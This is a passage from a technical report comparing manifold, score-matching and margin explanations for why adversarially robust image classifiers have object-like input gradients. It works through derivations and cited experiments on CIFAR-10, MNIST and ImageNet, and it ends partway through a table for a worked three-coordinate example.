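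$$\nabla f_i(x) \approx \nabla \log p(x \mid y{=}i)$$

The weak claim is that class-difference gradients approximate differences between those scores:

$$\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x) \approx \nabla \log p(x \mid y{=}i) - \nabla \log p(x \mid y{=}j)$$

The weak claim is a theorem for a classifier that outputs the true class probabilities. By Bayes' rule, $f_i - f_j$ equals $\log p(x \mid y{=}i) - \log p(x \mid y{=}j)$ plus a constant, and differentiating removes the constant. The strong claim does not follow, because the classifier with logits $x$ and $-x$ satisfies the weak claim exactly but gives the wrong sign for a score.

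The strong claim is harder to satisfy when the logits sum to zero. If the weak claim holds, the logit gradient of class $i$ is then the score of class $i$ minus the average score across all classes, so it matches the score of class $i$ only where that average is close to zero. This seems unlikely for photographs, because adding static makes an image less probable in every class, and subtracting the average removes this shared effect from the gradient.

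Generative adversarial networks have the same limitation. Their discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and its ideal output is the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that recovering the density of real images from that ratio requires the generator's density. A classifier's logit differences are also log ratios, so they compare classes without giving the density of any one class.

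Even the weak claim can fail for a network whose probabilities are nearly right. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of adding a ripple $\varepsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss. The loss changes by at most $\varepsilon$, but its slope can change by as much as $\varepsilon m$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss barely changes, but its slope can change by as much as 10.

This suggests a modest role for robust training, which should suppress any ripple steep enough to make the network sensitive to small perturbations. The class-difference gradients could then show information about the densities that the probabilities already contained, so robust training need not teach the network anything new about the data. But it also penalises genuine slopes, so the remaining gradient may not be accurate.

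### Score matching

Score matching is a method for fitting a density by its gradient. Hyvärinen introduced it in 2005, with the objective

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\,\big\|\nabla \log q(x) - \nabla \log p(x)\big\|^2$$

This looks impossible to minimise, because the data's score is unknown. Expanding the square gives three terms. The squared length of the data's score does not depend on the network, so training can ignore it. The squared length of the network's score is computable. The cross term is $-\int p\,\nabla \log q \cdot \nabla \log p\,dx$. Since $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$, integration by parts turns it into $\int p\,\mathrm{tr}(\nabla^2 \log q)\,dx$, provided that $p$ vanishes at the edges of the space. The result no longer contains the unknown score:

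$$J = \mathbb{E}_p\Big[\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2 \log q(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big\|\nabla \log q(x)\big\|^2\Big] + \text{const}$$

The trace of the Hessian, $\mathrm{tr}(\nabla^2 \log q)$, is the sum of the second derivatives of $\log q$ with respect to each pixel. Lowering it makes the log density curve downwards around the training images, so the images sit on peaks or ridges. The squared norm keeps the slopes from becoming too steep. For a classifier, the logit $f_i$ replaces $\log q$, and the average is taken over images of class $i$.

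Both terms are necessary. For normally distributed data with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, and a model $\log q = -ax^2/2$ plus a constant, the objective is $-a + a^2s^2/2$, which is smallest at the correct value, $a = 1/s^2$. Minimizing the squared norm alone would give $a = 0$, a flat density.

A gradient-norm penalty on the logits is therefore one part of score matching, and by itself it favours a flat density. The classification loss does not supply the missing part. Near images of class $i$, a network can classify perfectly by holding $f_i$ constant and lowering the other logits. The penalty on $\nabla f_i$ is then zero, and the implied density is no higher at an image of class $i$ than at nearby inputs.

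Penalizing a logit gradient at least restricts $h$. Adversarial training with a small radius resembles score matching less, because it amounts to penalizing the loss gradient, in which $h$ cancels.

Computing the Hessian trace directly is too expensive for a large network. Srinivas and Fleuret estimate it by adding small Gaussian noise $u$:

$$\mathrm{tr}(\nabla^2 f_i) \approx \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[f_i(x+u) - f_i(x)\big]$$

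The first-order effect of the noise averages to zero, so the average effect comes from the curvature. Score matching trains the network so that noise lowers the logit of the correct class. With finitely many images, however, the network can lower the objective without limit by placing a very sharp peak at each one. Srinivas and Fleuret prevented this with a small penalty on the squared trace. To test their hypothesis, they trained some networks with the resulting objective and others with an objective that worsens the density estimate.

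Matching the score is still easier than matching the density. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) describes score-based methods as "mode-blind". If the data form two well-separated clusters, the score near each is almost the same whether they hold equal or very unequal shares of the data. This is a serious problem for estimating densities but not for an account of gradients.

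### Denoising as a way to estimate the score

In 2011 Pascal Vincent connected score matching to removing noise from images. Let $\tilde x = x + u$ be a noisy image, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel, and let $p_\sigma$ be the density of such images. Each clean image $x$ contributes a Gaussian bump to $p_\sigma$, and the gradient of that bump at $\tilde x$ is the bump's height times $(x - \tilde x)/\sigma^2$. Adding up the bumps and dividing by $p_\sigma(\tilde x)$ weights each clean image by the probability that it was the source of $\tilde x$:

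$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde x] - \tilde x}{\sigma^2}$$

The expectation is the average clean image given the noisy one, which is also the optimal output for a network trained to denoise images with the least squared error. The score is therefore the denoised image minus the noisy image, divided by $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma = 0.1$ and the denoiser lowers a pixel from 0.70 to 0.65, that pixel's entry in the score is −5.

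Srinivas and colleagues could use a diffusion model as their reference for the score because diffusion models learn to denoise. The score of the noisy images depends on the noise level $\sigma$. At a clean photograph, the score corresponds to what a denoiser would change, usually edges and fine texture. A score can therefore resemble the object without carrying any information about its class.

Combining this formula with the weak claim gives a more direct picture of noise training. If a classifier outputs the true class probabilities for noisy images, then

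$$\nabla f_i(\tilde x) - \nabla f_j(\tilde x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde x, y{=}i] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde x, y{=}j]}{\sigma^2}$$

The noisy image cancels, leaving the best reconstruction if the image shows, say, a cat minus the best reconstruction if it shows a dog. The gradient is zero where the two reconstructions agree, as they might on the background. Elsewhere, it shows how a cat would differ from a dog in that position, which is close to what people mean when they call a gradient object-like.

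The identity is exact only for a perfect classifier of noisy images. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a noisy CIFAR-10 image is a Euclidean distance of about 5.5 from its clean original, so a network trained on such images rarely receives inputs as clean as the photographs researchers usually use to compute gradients. Adversarial training has no comparable identity because its perturbations depend on the network and do not follow a fixed distribution.

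### Adversarial training and the implied density

Srinivas and Fleuret note that score matching and adversarial training both involve controlling gradient norms and both produce perceptually aligned gradients. They only conjecture that score matching may have outcomes similar to those of adversarial training. The score-matching account depends on the converse, that adversarial training improves the implied density. Beadini and Masi (2022) likewise only hoped that a density-based view would explain why robust models have more structured loss gradients.

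Work on this question uses energy, which is the negative log density up to a constant, so low energy corresponds to high implied density. A classifier has a joint energy $E(x,y) = -f_y(x)$ and a marginal energy $E(x) = -\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$. The cross-entropy loss is the difference between them, $L = E(x,y) - E(x)$.

An energy-based model learns by lowering the energy of training images and raising the energy of its own samples. It usually produces those samples with Langevin dynamics, which moves towards lower energy and adds noise at each step. Grathwohl and colleagues noticed that adversarial training also generates inputs by following gradients and then adjusts the weights in response.

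Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* that adversarial training reaches a good energy function by the opposite route. The attack searches for nearby images with high joint energy, $E(x,y)$, and the weight update lowers their energy. Repeating this should leave the joint energy low and flat around real images. They tracked both steps over 50 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 and found that, as expected, the attacks raised $E(x,y)$ and the updates lowered it. The updates sometimes raised $E(x)$ and sometimes lowered it, so they concluded that training does not optimise $E(x)$ well.

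These are measurements rather than a proof, and they do not show that the gradient matches the score, since a perfectly flat energy has zero gradient. Zhu and colleagues also plot the energy around one photograph along two random directions to illustrate the flatness. Random directions in pixel space lie almost entirely off the manifold, so the manifold account predicts the same plot.

They also apply the idea to training with random noise, which they regard as a less efficient way of finding high-energy images. Networks trained with noise of strength 24/255 generated recognisable cars, birds and ships, but noise of strength 8/255 was too weak.

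Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, offer a derivation. Maximising the joint likelihood of images and labels changes the weights $\theta$ along the average of $\nabla_\theta f_y(x) - \nabla_\theta f_{\hat y}(\hat x)$, where $(x,y)$ is a training pair and $(\hat x,\hat y)$ is a sample from the model. Wang and colleagues add and subtract $\nabla_\theta f_y(\hat x)$:

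$$\underbrace{\nabla_\theta f_y(x) - \nabla_\theta f_y(\hat x)}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\nabla_\theta f_y(\hat x) - \nabla_\theta f_{\hat y}(\hat x)}_{\text{contrastive}}$$

The contrastive part, averaged over $\hat y$, is the step that lowers the cross-entropy loss for label $y$ at $\hat x$. If $\hat x$ is an adversarial example made from $x$, this step is the adversarial training update. They conclude that adversarial training is a "(biased)" form of maximum likelihood training, and that this explains why robust models can generate images.

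The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on treating adversarial examples as samples from the model. Wang and colleagues support this treatment by comparing an untargeted attack with Langevin dynamics. Both contain a term that raises $q(x)$, but the attack also pushes the image away from the correct label and stays within a small ball around the training image. Wang and colleagues do not show that the resulting images have the model's distribution.

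A larger problem is that standard adversarial training omits the consistency part, the only part of the likelihood update that could determine $h$. Adding $h$ to every logit changes the consistency part, which compares two images, but not the contrastive part, whose two terms use the same image. Wang and colleagues say that TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, restores the consistency part by penalising differences between the predicted probabilities for the clean and perturbed images. They infer that equal probabilities mean equal logits, but $h$ can differ between the two images without changing the probabilities. The derivation can therefore support at most the weak claim.

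Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) measured the marginal energy $E(x)$ directly in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*. In non-robust networks, untargeted attacks lowered $E(x)$ steeply, so attacked images had a higher implied density than the original photographs. This is consistent with the rise in $E(x,y)$ that Zhu and colleagues found, because an attack can increase the loss by raising $E(x,y)$ while lowering $E(x)$. Among the leading networks on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, more robust networks tended to have a smaller gap in marginal energy between clean and attacked images. Mirza and colleagues note that adversarial training does not explicitly enforce this.

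The smaller gap need not have anything to do with the data density. If a network's logits sum to zero, its marginal energy is simply the average log probability that it gives to the classes:

$$E(x) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_j \log p_j(x)$$

With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an energy of about −1.2, while 0.999 and 0.001 give about −3.5. An attack that makes the network extremely confident in a wrong answer therefore lowers the energy. A robust network's probabilities change less under attack, so its energy changes less too.

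Equal energies are also the wrong target for a model of the data, which should assign photographs a higher density than adversarial images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) gives adversarial images as an example of the low-density regions where energy should be high. Adversarial training corrects a density that ranks adversarial images above photographs, but it only makes the two equal.

In *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025), much the same group, followed up by trying to control the energy during training. The gap in marginal energy diverged when networks began to lose robustness on test images, and a penalty that smoothed the energy reduced this loss of robustness. Smoothing the energy therefore seems to help robustness, but the experiment does not test whether smoothing turns the gradient towards the score.

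Zhu and colleagues generated better images from a robust classifier by following the gradient of $E(x,y)$ alone than by following the gradient of the loss, which also includes $E(x)$. This may be because the loss gradient shrinks as the network grows confident, so that the fresh noise their procedure adds at every step would overwhelm it. A more complicated explanation is that robust training has given $h$ some useful content, since $h$ affects the gradient of $E(x,y)$ but cancels from the loss gradient.

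Adding explicit density training has a clearer effect. Zhu and colleagues combined a $\log q(x)$ term with attacks on the joint energy, which raised the Inception Score on CIFAR-10 from 7.50 to 8.80. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (Korst and Asadulaev, 2022) compared a robust classifier with a model trained both adversarially and as an energy-based model. The robust classifier had a Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) of 85.12, and the combined model had 41.17. The two models generated images by different procedures, which may explain some of the difference. Still, adversarial training alone does not seem to have fitted the density well, since explicit density training could improve on it so much.

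Some evidence also suggests that fitting a density produces robustness. *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) reports that a class-conditional energy model, trained without adversarial training, withstood large $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10 better than a leading adversarially trained network. However, its accuracy on clean images was only 49.6%, and it adjusted each image with 10 sampling steps before classifying it, which may have removed some of the perturbation.

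## The margin account: gradients follow from distance to the boundary

The margin account uses only the image, the gradient and the distance to the nearest decision boundary, whereas the manifold and score-matching accounts refer to something outside the classifier, either the surface that images lie near or the density they follow. It comes from *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, where Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) hypothesised that a gradient matches its image more closely as the distance to the boundary grows. They started from a case in which this must be true.

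### Linear classifiers

Take a two-class linear classifier with no bias, which decides by the sign of $\langle x, z\rangle$, the inner product of the image with the weight vector $z$. The shortest way from an image to the boundary runs along $z$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $z$, the margin is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

Since $z$ is also the input gradient, the margin equals the absolute inner product of the image with its gradient, divided by the gradient's length. Etmann and colleagues call this quantity the alignment, and for a general output $f$ it is the image alignment

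$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla f(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

For an image with two pixels, $x = (3, 4)$, the gradient $(1, 0)$ gives a margin and an alignment of 3. The gradient $(3, 4)$ gives 5 for both, which is the length of the vector $x$ and the largest value possible.

In a linear classifier without a bias, margin and alignment are the same number, so this case is not evidence for the account. Adding a bias $b$ breaks the equality, because the margin becomes $|\langle x, z\rangle + b|/\|z\|$ while the alignment does not change. If $z$ is perpendicular to the image $x$, the alignment is zero, but the margin can be arbitrarily large. If the bias cancels $\langle x, z\rangle$, the image lies on the boundary, but its gradient can still be well aligned.

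### Linearized robustness

Finding the exact distance to the boundary of a deep network is usually infeasible. Etmann and colleagues replace the network with its linear approximation at the image. Let $i$ be the predicted class. Its lead over class $j$ is $f_i - f_j$, and a step against the class-difference gradient reduces this lead at a rate equal to the gradient's length. The linearized robustness is the distance at which the first rival catches up:

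$$\tilde\rho(x) = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\|}$$

A lead of 6 and a class-difference gradient of length 3 give a distance of 6/3 = 2. This formula is exact if the network is affine (linear plus a constant) between the input and the boundary. Networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, are affine only within small regions, which usually end before reaching the boundary.

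Etmann and colleagues define image alignment using the logit gradient of the predicted class. The margin depends only on differences between logits, so it cannot determine this alignment without a further assumption about the logits. They avoid this problem with a second measure, the binarized alignment $\alpha^\dagger$, which replaces the logit gradient with the class-difference gradient $g = \nabla f_i - \nabla f_j$ for the closest rival $j$.

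### The homogeneous decomposition

Binarized alignment equals linearized robustness in many networks that are far from linear. Suppose that multiplying the input by any positive number $a$ multiplies the output by $a$, so that $f(ax) = a f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ and setting $a = 1$ gives Euler's theorem for such functions:

$$f(x) = \langle x, \nabla f(x)\rangle$$

A ReLU network without biases has this property, because doubling the image doubles the output of every unit. The lead of class $i$ over class $j$ is then $\langle x, g\rangle$, and dividing by $\|g\|$ gives $\tilde\rho(x) = \alpha^\dagger(x)$ for a network of any depth.

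Most networks do have biases. Scaling the biases together with the image restores the property, so the same theorem splits each logit into two parts:

$$f_i(x) = \langle x, \nabla_x f_i(x)\rangle + \underbrace{\langle b, \nabla_b f_i(x)\rangle}_{\beta_i(x)}$$

Here $b$ collects all the biases in the network. The term $\beta_i$ is constant within each affine region. Writing $\beta = \beta_i - \beta_j$, and a hat for a vector rescaled to length one, Theorem 2 of Etmann and colleagues follows from the triangle inequality:

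$$\tilde\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, g\rangle + \beta|}{\|g\|} \;\le\; \alpha^\dagger(x) + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|} \;\le\; \alpha(x) + \|x\|\,\|\hat g - \widehat{\nabla f_i}\| + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|}$$

This is an upper bound on the margin. If the margin doubles, the bound must be at least as large as the new margin, but the bias term can account for the whole increase while alignment stays the same or falls. The theorem forces alignment to grow only when the other terms are small. Higher alignment also does not guarantee a larger margin, because a quantity need not rise when its upper bound does. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless cites the bound as motivation for training a network for alignment to make it robust.

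The angle term, introduced by moving from the class-difference gradient to the logit gradient, is rarely small. When the two gradients are 60 degrees apart, it equals $\|x\|$. The second inequality is then trivially true, because the binarized alignment cannot exceed $\|x\|$. If 1,000 logit gradients had equal lengths, equal angles between them and a sum of zero, each would be at about 45 degrees to the class-difference gradients, and the term would still be $0.77\,\|x\|$.

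Etmann and colleagues also prove a version that removes the bias term by shifting the image along $g$ and measuring the alignment at the shifted point. This helps only if the shifted image is close to the original. They acknowledge that the right-hand sides can be much larger than the margin, and they offer the inequalities mainly to explain how margin and alignment differ.

### Medians and individual images

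Etmann and colleagues tested the hypothesis on networks trained with a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient. They trained 16 small convolutional networks on MNIST, with penalty strengths from 10 to 180,000. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, at seven strengths from $10^4$ to $10^7$. For each model, they estimated the margins of 1,000 validation images using three attacks of differing sophistication and calculated the linearized robustness.

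On ImageNet, models with larger median margins had larger median alignments with every margin estimate used. On MNIST, the median alignment rose at first, then levelled off while the margins kept growing.

Comparing images within a single model gives a different result. On MNIST, images further from the boundary had clearly higher alignment. On ImageNet, there was no visible correlation in any of the models. A poor estimate of the margin probably doesn't explain the ImageNet result, because on both datasets linearized robustness correlated tightly with the distances found by the strongest attack.

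Etmann and colleagues give a statistical explanation for how the medians can rise together even if the images show no relation. On ImageNet, the inner product of an image with its unit-length gradient had a median of about zero, so the median of its absolute value, which is the median alignment, measures how widely the inner products are spread. This spread grew with the margin.

A wider spread does not require gradients to match their own images. If images have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, their inner products with a fixed unit vector $v$ have variance $v^\top \Sigma v$. This variance is larger when $v$ points in a direction along which photographs vary a lot, such as broad patches of light and dark. A smoother gradient could therefore raise the median alignment even if each gradient were paired with an unrelated image. The absolute value also hides the sign, so alignment can be high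 even when the gradient is closer to a photographic negative of the image than to the image itself.

### The explanation by linearity

Their other explanation concerns how much of a network's lead comes from the linear part $\langle x, g\rangle$ and how much from the bias part $\beta$. On MNIST, the median size of the linear part was close to the median lead until the median margin reached about 2.4. It then dropped quickly to less than half the lead, and the alignment levelled off at about the same point. Past that point the biases supplied the extra margin, which the bound allows, so the result fits Theorem 2 well.

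On ImageNet the linear part instead rose from about 40% of the median lead in the least robust model to almost 100% in the most robust. Etmann and colleagues conjecture that the penalty makes these models more linear, and that alignment therefore rises both because the margin grows and because the link between the two gets stronger. They attribute the missing correlation to the high degree of non-linearity that any accurate ImageNet classifier needs.

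Linearized robustness is accurate when the network is close to affine between the image and the boundary, and the attacks suggest that it is accurate enough. For margin and alignment to agree, the affine function must also have a negligible constant, which is still in doubt. A network can be almost perfectly affine around a photograph and still get most of its margin from that constant.

The ImageNet figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. In the first inequality of Theorem 2, the binarized alignment's share of the right-hand side rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85. If 0.85 were typical of single images, the bias term, which limits how far the margin can differ from the alignment, would be about 18% as large as the alignment. Margin and binarized alignment would then correlate strongly. Yet Etmann and colleagues report that their observations, apparently including the lack of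 correlation, hold for binarized alignment too. Perhaps the share varies widely between images, which the medians would not show, or perhaps the correlation is missing only for the logit gradient, the one they plotted.

Taken at face value, the missing correlation rules out the most direct form of the account on ImageNet, in which an image's distance from the boundary determines how closely its gradient aligns with the image. Margin could still have an effect that is hidden by other variation, such as differences in brightness and contrast, which change $\|x\|$ and so the alignment. The data support a weaker claim about whole models, that a stronger penalty raises both medians. Because the penalty differed between models, it may have raised each median separately. Etmann and colleagues used only this one method of making networks robust, and they say that further experiments should try others.

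### Gradients and boundary normals

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, keep the boundary but give the work to its smoothness. They argue that a robust network's gradient at an image is close to the normal of the nearest boundary, the vector perpendicular to it. Let $x'$ be the nearest boundary point, and suppose that the gradient changes by at most $k$ per unit of distance. Then

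$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x')\| \le k\,\|x - x'\|$$

A larger margin weakens this bound, so robust training has to lower $k$ by more than it raises the distance. It seems to do so in practice. For pre-trained ResNet50s on ImageNet, the difference between the two gradients averaged 8.48 in a standard model and 0.41 in one trained against Euclidean perturbations, although shorter gradients may explain some of this drop. The comparison also uses the gradient of a single logit at $x'$ as the normal, but the class-difference gradient is perpendicular to the boundary.

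Their measurements also count against boundary normals as the explanation. They calculated the share of each gradient that falls inside a box drawn around the object. In the standard model, the share was 0.47 at both the image and the boundary point, so making the image's gradient match the boundary normal would not have concentrated it more on the object. Robust training changed the gradients in both places, and the share in the robust model was 0.60 at each. However, within the standard model, images whose two gradients were closer together tended to have a larger share inside the box, with a correlation of 0.46, which is some evidence for the boundary-normal explanation.

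### Aligned Jacobians and sparse data

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) restores the link between alignment and margin in theory, under stronger assumptions. The paper defines a classifier as normal-aligned if, at every training example $x$, each row of the Jacobian $J_x$ is a multiple of $x$. These rows are the logit gradients at $x$, so every logit gradient at a training image would be a brighter, dimmer or inverted copy of the image.

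Their Theorem 1 states that such a classifier minimises the training loss when the total squared length of the Jacobian and the offset $b_x$ is limited at each training example. The output at the example is $J_x x + b_x$, so any part of a row perpendicular to $x$ counts towards the limit without affecting the output. It is therefore best for every row to point along $x$. The theorem assumes a convex, non-negative, differentiable loss and a dataset that is "sparse" for the model, meaning that normal-aligned versions of the model can change the loss on one example without changing it on any other.

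Theorem 2 states that this classifier also has maximal linearized robustness on the training data, meaning the robustness of its linear approximation at each example. Walker and colleagues compare only affine functions that classify the example correctly and whose offsets satisfy $|b_y - b_c| \le \kappa\,\|J_y - J_c\|$ for the correct class $y$ and every other class $c$. Without such a limit, a constant function would be the most robust, since no perturbation changes its output. They argue that weight decay imposes a similar limit in practice. No function that meets these conditions has a margin above $\|x\| + \kappa$, and reaching that value requires class-difference gradients parallel to the image.

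Reaching the maximum also requires the offsets to be at their limit, which the proof treats as obvious. The optimum in Theorem 1 has $J_x = c\,x^\top$ and $b_x = c$ for some vector $c$, so its ratio of offset to gradient is always $1/\|x\|$, and it reaches the maximum only if $\kappa$ equals $1/\|x\|$. If $\kappa$ is larger, the same gradients with larger offsets would give a larger margin. This problem disappears without biases. In that case, Etmann and colleagues used Euler's theorem to show that the margin equals the binarized alignment. Theorem 1 then describes the extreme case, where the gradient is parallel to the image and the alignment is largest.

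A network with biases can have perfect alignment and almost no margin. Walker and colleagues show how to build a normal-aligned network with one hidden layer, in which each hidden unit responds to a single training image. If all images have length one and the largest inner product between $x$ and another image is $m$, the correct class no longer scores above the others at a distance of $(1-m)/2$ from $x$. When $m = 0.98$, the image alignment is 1, its maximum, and the margin is 0.01.

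The sparsity assumption is the main obstacle to applying the theorem to photographs. When Walker and colleagues trained a small network on 2,000 MNIST digits, alignment fell as they added more rotation, shifting and noise to the training images. Photograph classifiers normally train with such augmentation. But when they trained networks robustly on a fixed amount of CIFAR-10 data, larger networks had more alignment, so real classifiers may approach the theorem's optimum to some degree. However, the theorem describes only gradients at training images, and most demonstrations of perceptual alignment use new images.

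### Resemblance to the image and to an object

For a photograph of a dog, a gradient proportional to the whole image has the highest possible image alignment, even though it reproduces the background as faithfully as the dog. If the dog accounts for half of the image's squared length, a gradient showing only the dog has 71% of the maximum alignment, though a person would probably prefer it. Alignment also depends on how one normalises the pixels. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability, and give the blank regions of MNIST as an example. Blank pixels add nothing to the inner product, so correctly marking where a stroke is absent makes the gradient longer and lowers its alignment.

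Gradients towards a class that the image does not contain are harder for the margin account to explain. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) gives the example of pushing an image towards the class "dog". If a robust network's gradients add dog-like features, as the results of Tsipras and colleagues suggest they can, those features cannot come from the gradients resembling the input, because the input does not have them.

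The problem is clearest at the optimum in Theorem 1. For cross-entropy loss, the logit gradient of the correct class is a positive multiple of the image, and that of every other class is a negative multiple. At a photograph of a cat, the gradient for "dog" would be an inverted cat, so following it would fade the cat without producing a dog.

In a real network the gradient for "dog" has other components, but image alignment constrains only the one that lies along the image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so there are 150,527 perpendicular directions in which a large margin does not constrain the gradient. The margin account can therefore address why gradients highlight what is already in a photograph, but not why they can generate images, which Srinivas and colleagues treat as a separate property. Santurkar and colleagues generated dogs and birds starting from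 coloured blur, and a gradient that only resembled its input would have added more blur.

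## What all three accounts predict

All three accounts predict most of what people have observed in robust models' gradients, although the margin account explains generated images poorly. The table lists five shared predictions and each account's reason for them. Gradient ascent here means repeatedly moving an image along the gradient of one class's logit.

| Robust models have | Manifold account | Score-matching account | Margin account |
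|---|---|---|---|
| less high-frequency noise in their gradients | Natural images vary little in fine detail, so most fine-grained directions lie off the manifold | At a clean image, the score of noisy images is small in patterns that vary less than the noise | Fine patterns are faint, so relying on them lets a small change reverse the decision |
| more visible object structure | Changes along the manifold are changes to things in the picture | The gradient shows what would make the image more typical of its class | The gradient aligns with the image, and the object is in the image |
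| gradients more similar to a diffusion model's score | The gradient and the score both lie near the manifold | This is the account's central claim | The gradient and the score both trace outlines in the image |
| better images from gradient ascent | Each step stays closer to natural images | Each step leads to a more probable image of the class | Faint static no longer changes the class, so a successful path needs large changes |
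| the same effects under several training methods | Reducing sensitivity costs least off the manifold, whatever the method | Reducing sensitivity removes steep ripples that the class probabilities do not need | Every method moves the boundary away from the images |

None of these observations favours one account over the others. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* correctly describes the manifold explanation as consistent with the wider literature on perceptual alignment, but that literature is about as consistent with the other two explanations.

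### The evidence behind the table

An image's low frequencies are its broad patches of light and dark, and its high frequencies are the differences between neighbouring pixels. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) added wave patterns of one frequency at a time to CIFAR-10 images and recorded how often networks then misclassified them. A standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both made networks much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest ones. With noise of only the lowest frequencies, the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks each made more than twice as many errors as the standard one. Robust training therefore reduces a network's sensitivity and also shifts some of it to coarser patterns.

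Those perturbations were too large for the gradient alone to predict their effect. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, link the gradient to frequency sensitivity more directly. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves and preserves lengths and angles, so the Fourier transform of the input gradient is exactly the gradient with respect to the strengths of those waves. If a network's gradient looks smooth, the network barely responds to small high-frequency changes, so the first row of the table largely restates robustness to one kind of perturbation.

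Krishnamachari and colleagues measured how the loss gradient's squared length is distributed across frequencies, averaging over 1,000 validation images for each dataset. The distribution depended on the dataset and architecture as well as the training method, so a fair comparison between a standard and a robust model has to use the same dataset and architecture for both. Their measure also averages the three colour channels before the transform, so noise that raises red and lowers green by the same amount would cancel, even though it would be visible in a picture of the gradient.

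High-frequency content in a standard network's gradient may look like static but still contain faint patterns that distinguish the classes. When Yin and colleagues filtered ImageNet photographs to leave only high frequencies, people could hardly see what remained, but networks trained on the filtered images still reached 50% accuracy.

Greater reliance on shape could also be enough to give robust models' gradients clearer object structure. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that robust models rely more on shape. This would fit all three accounts too, since an outline is a large feature that a small perturbation cannot remove.

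Srinivas and colleagues compared classifier gradients with a diffusion model's score to test the manifold account. They used the score only as a stand-in for the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier, reasoning that both lie on the same data manifold. Of the accounts in the table, the margin account gives the weakest reason to expect a classifier's gradient to resemble the score. A gradient that traces an image's edges should look somewhat like a denoiser's corrections, which also concentrate on edges, but a large margin does not guarantee any closer match.

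In the score-matching account, gradient ascent on a logit climbs to a peak of the network's implied density, since, as Srinivas and Fleuret point out, it is Langevin dynamics without the added noise. If that density resembles the data's, the peak should resemble an image of the class. The manifold account requires only that the path stay near natural images. In standard networks it apparently does not. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* tracked the angle between the loss gradient and the tangent space while an attack reconstructed images, and found that the two stayed poorly aligned throughout.

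Kaur and colleagues compared smoothed networks with noise levels $\sigma$ of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At the highest level, gradient ascent tended to produce a single coherent object, while at the lowest it scattered fragments of the class across the image. All three accounts would predict this trend, because more noise should suppress more off-manifold response, smooth the density whose score the gradient might match, and move the boundary further away. Even the better images often lacked overall coherence. One solar dish, for example, was made of several overlapping dishes.

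Kaur and colleagues' main result is that smoothed networks show the same effect as adversarially trained ones. This counts against explanations that depend on a peculiarity of adversarial training, such as its use of the model's own gradients to choose perturbations. But all three accounts refer to properties of the trained classifier and can apply to any method that produces those properties, so Kaur and colleagues described the cause of the effect as unclear.

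### An example with three coordinates

The following example, which is original to this report, shows how one training setting can change all three proposed causes at once.

Suppose that an image has only three coordinates, which stand for coarse, medium and fine patterns. Two equally common classes have Gaussian distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $S$:

$$\mu = (1,\; 0.1,\; 0.01), \qquad S = \mathrm{diag}(1,\; 0.01,\; 0.0001)$$

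The standard deviations are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, so each class mean is one standard deviation from zero in every coordinate. All three coordinates are equally informative about the class and differ only in scale. This imitates photographs, in which fine detail is faint but still useful for classification.

Now add independent Gaussian noise of variance $t$ to each coordinate, as noise training does. The covariance becomes $S + tI$, and the log ratio of the two class densities is

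$$\log\frac{p_t(x \mid +)}{p_t(x \mid -)} = 2\,w \cdot x, \qquad w = (S + tI)^{-1}\mu$$

The best classifier of the noisy data is therefore linear, and its class-difference gradient is $2w$ at every image. Each entry of $w$ is the class mean in that coordinate divided by the total variance there. Without noise, the finest coordinate has a weight of $0.01/0.0001 = 100$, because a signal that faint needs a large weight to count as much as the others. Noise of variance 0.1 raises the total variance to 0.1001, which reduces the weight to about 0.1.

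| Noise variance $t$ | Gradient direction $w$ | Squared gradient in the finest coordinate | Margin at the class mean | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
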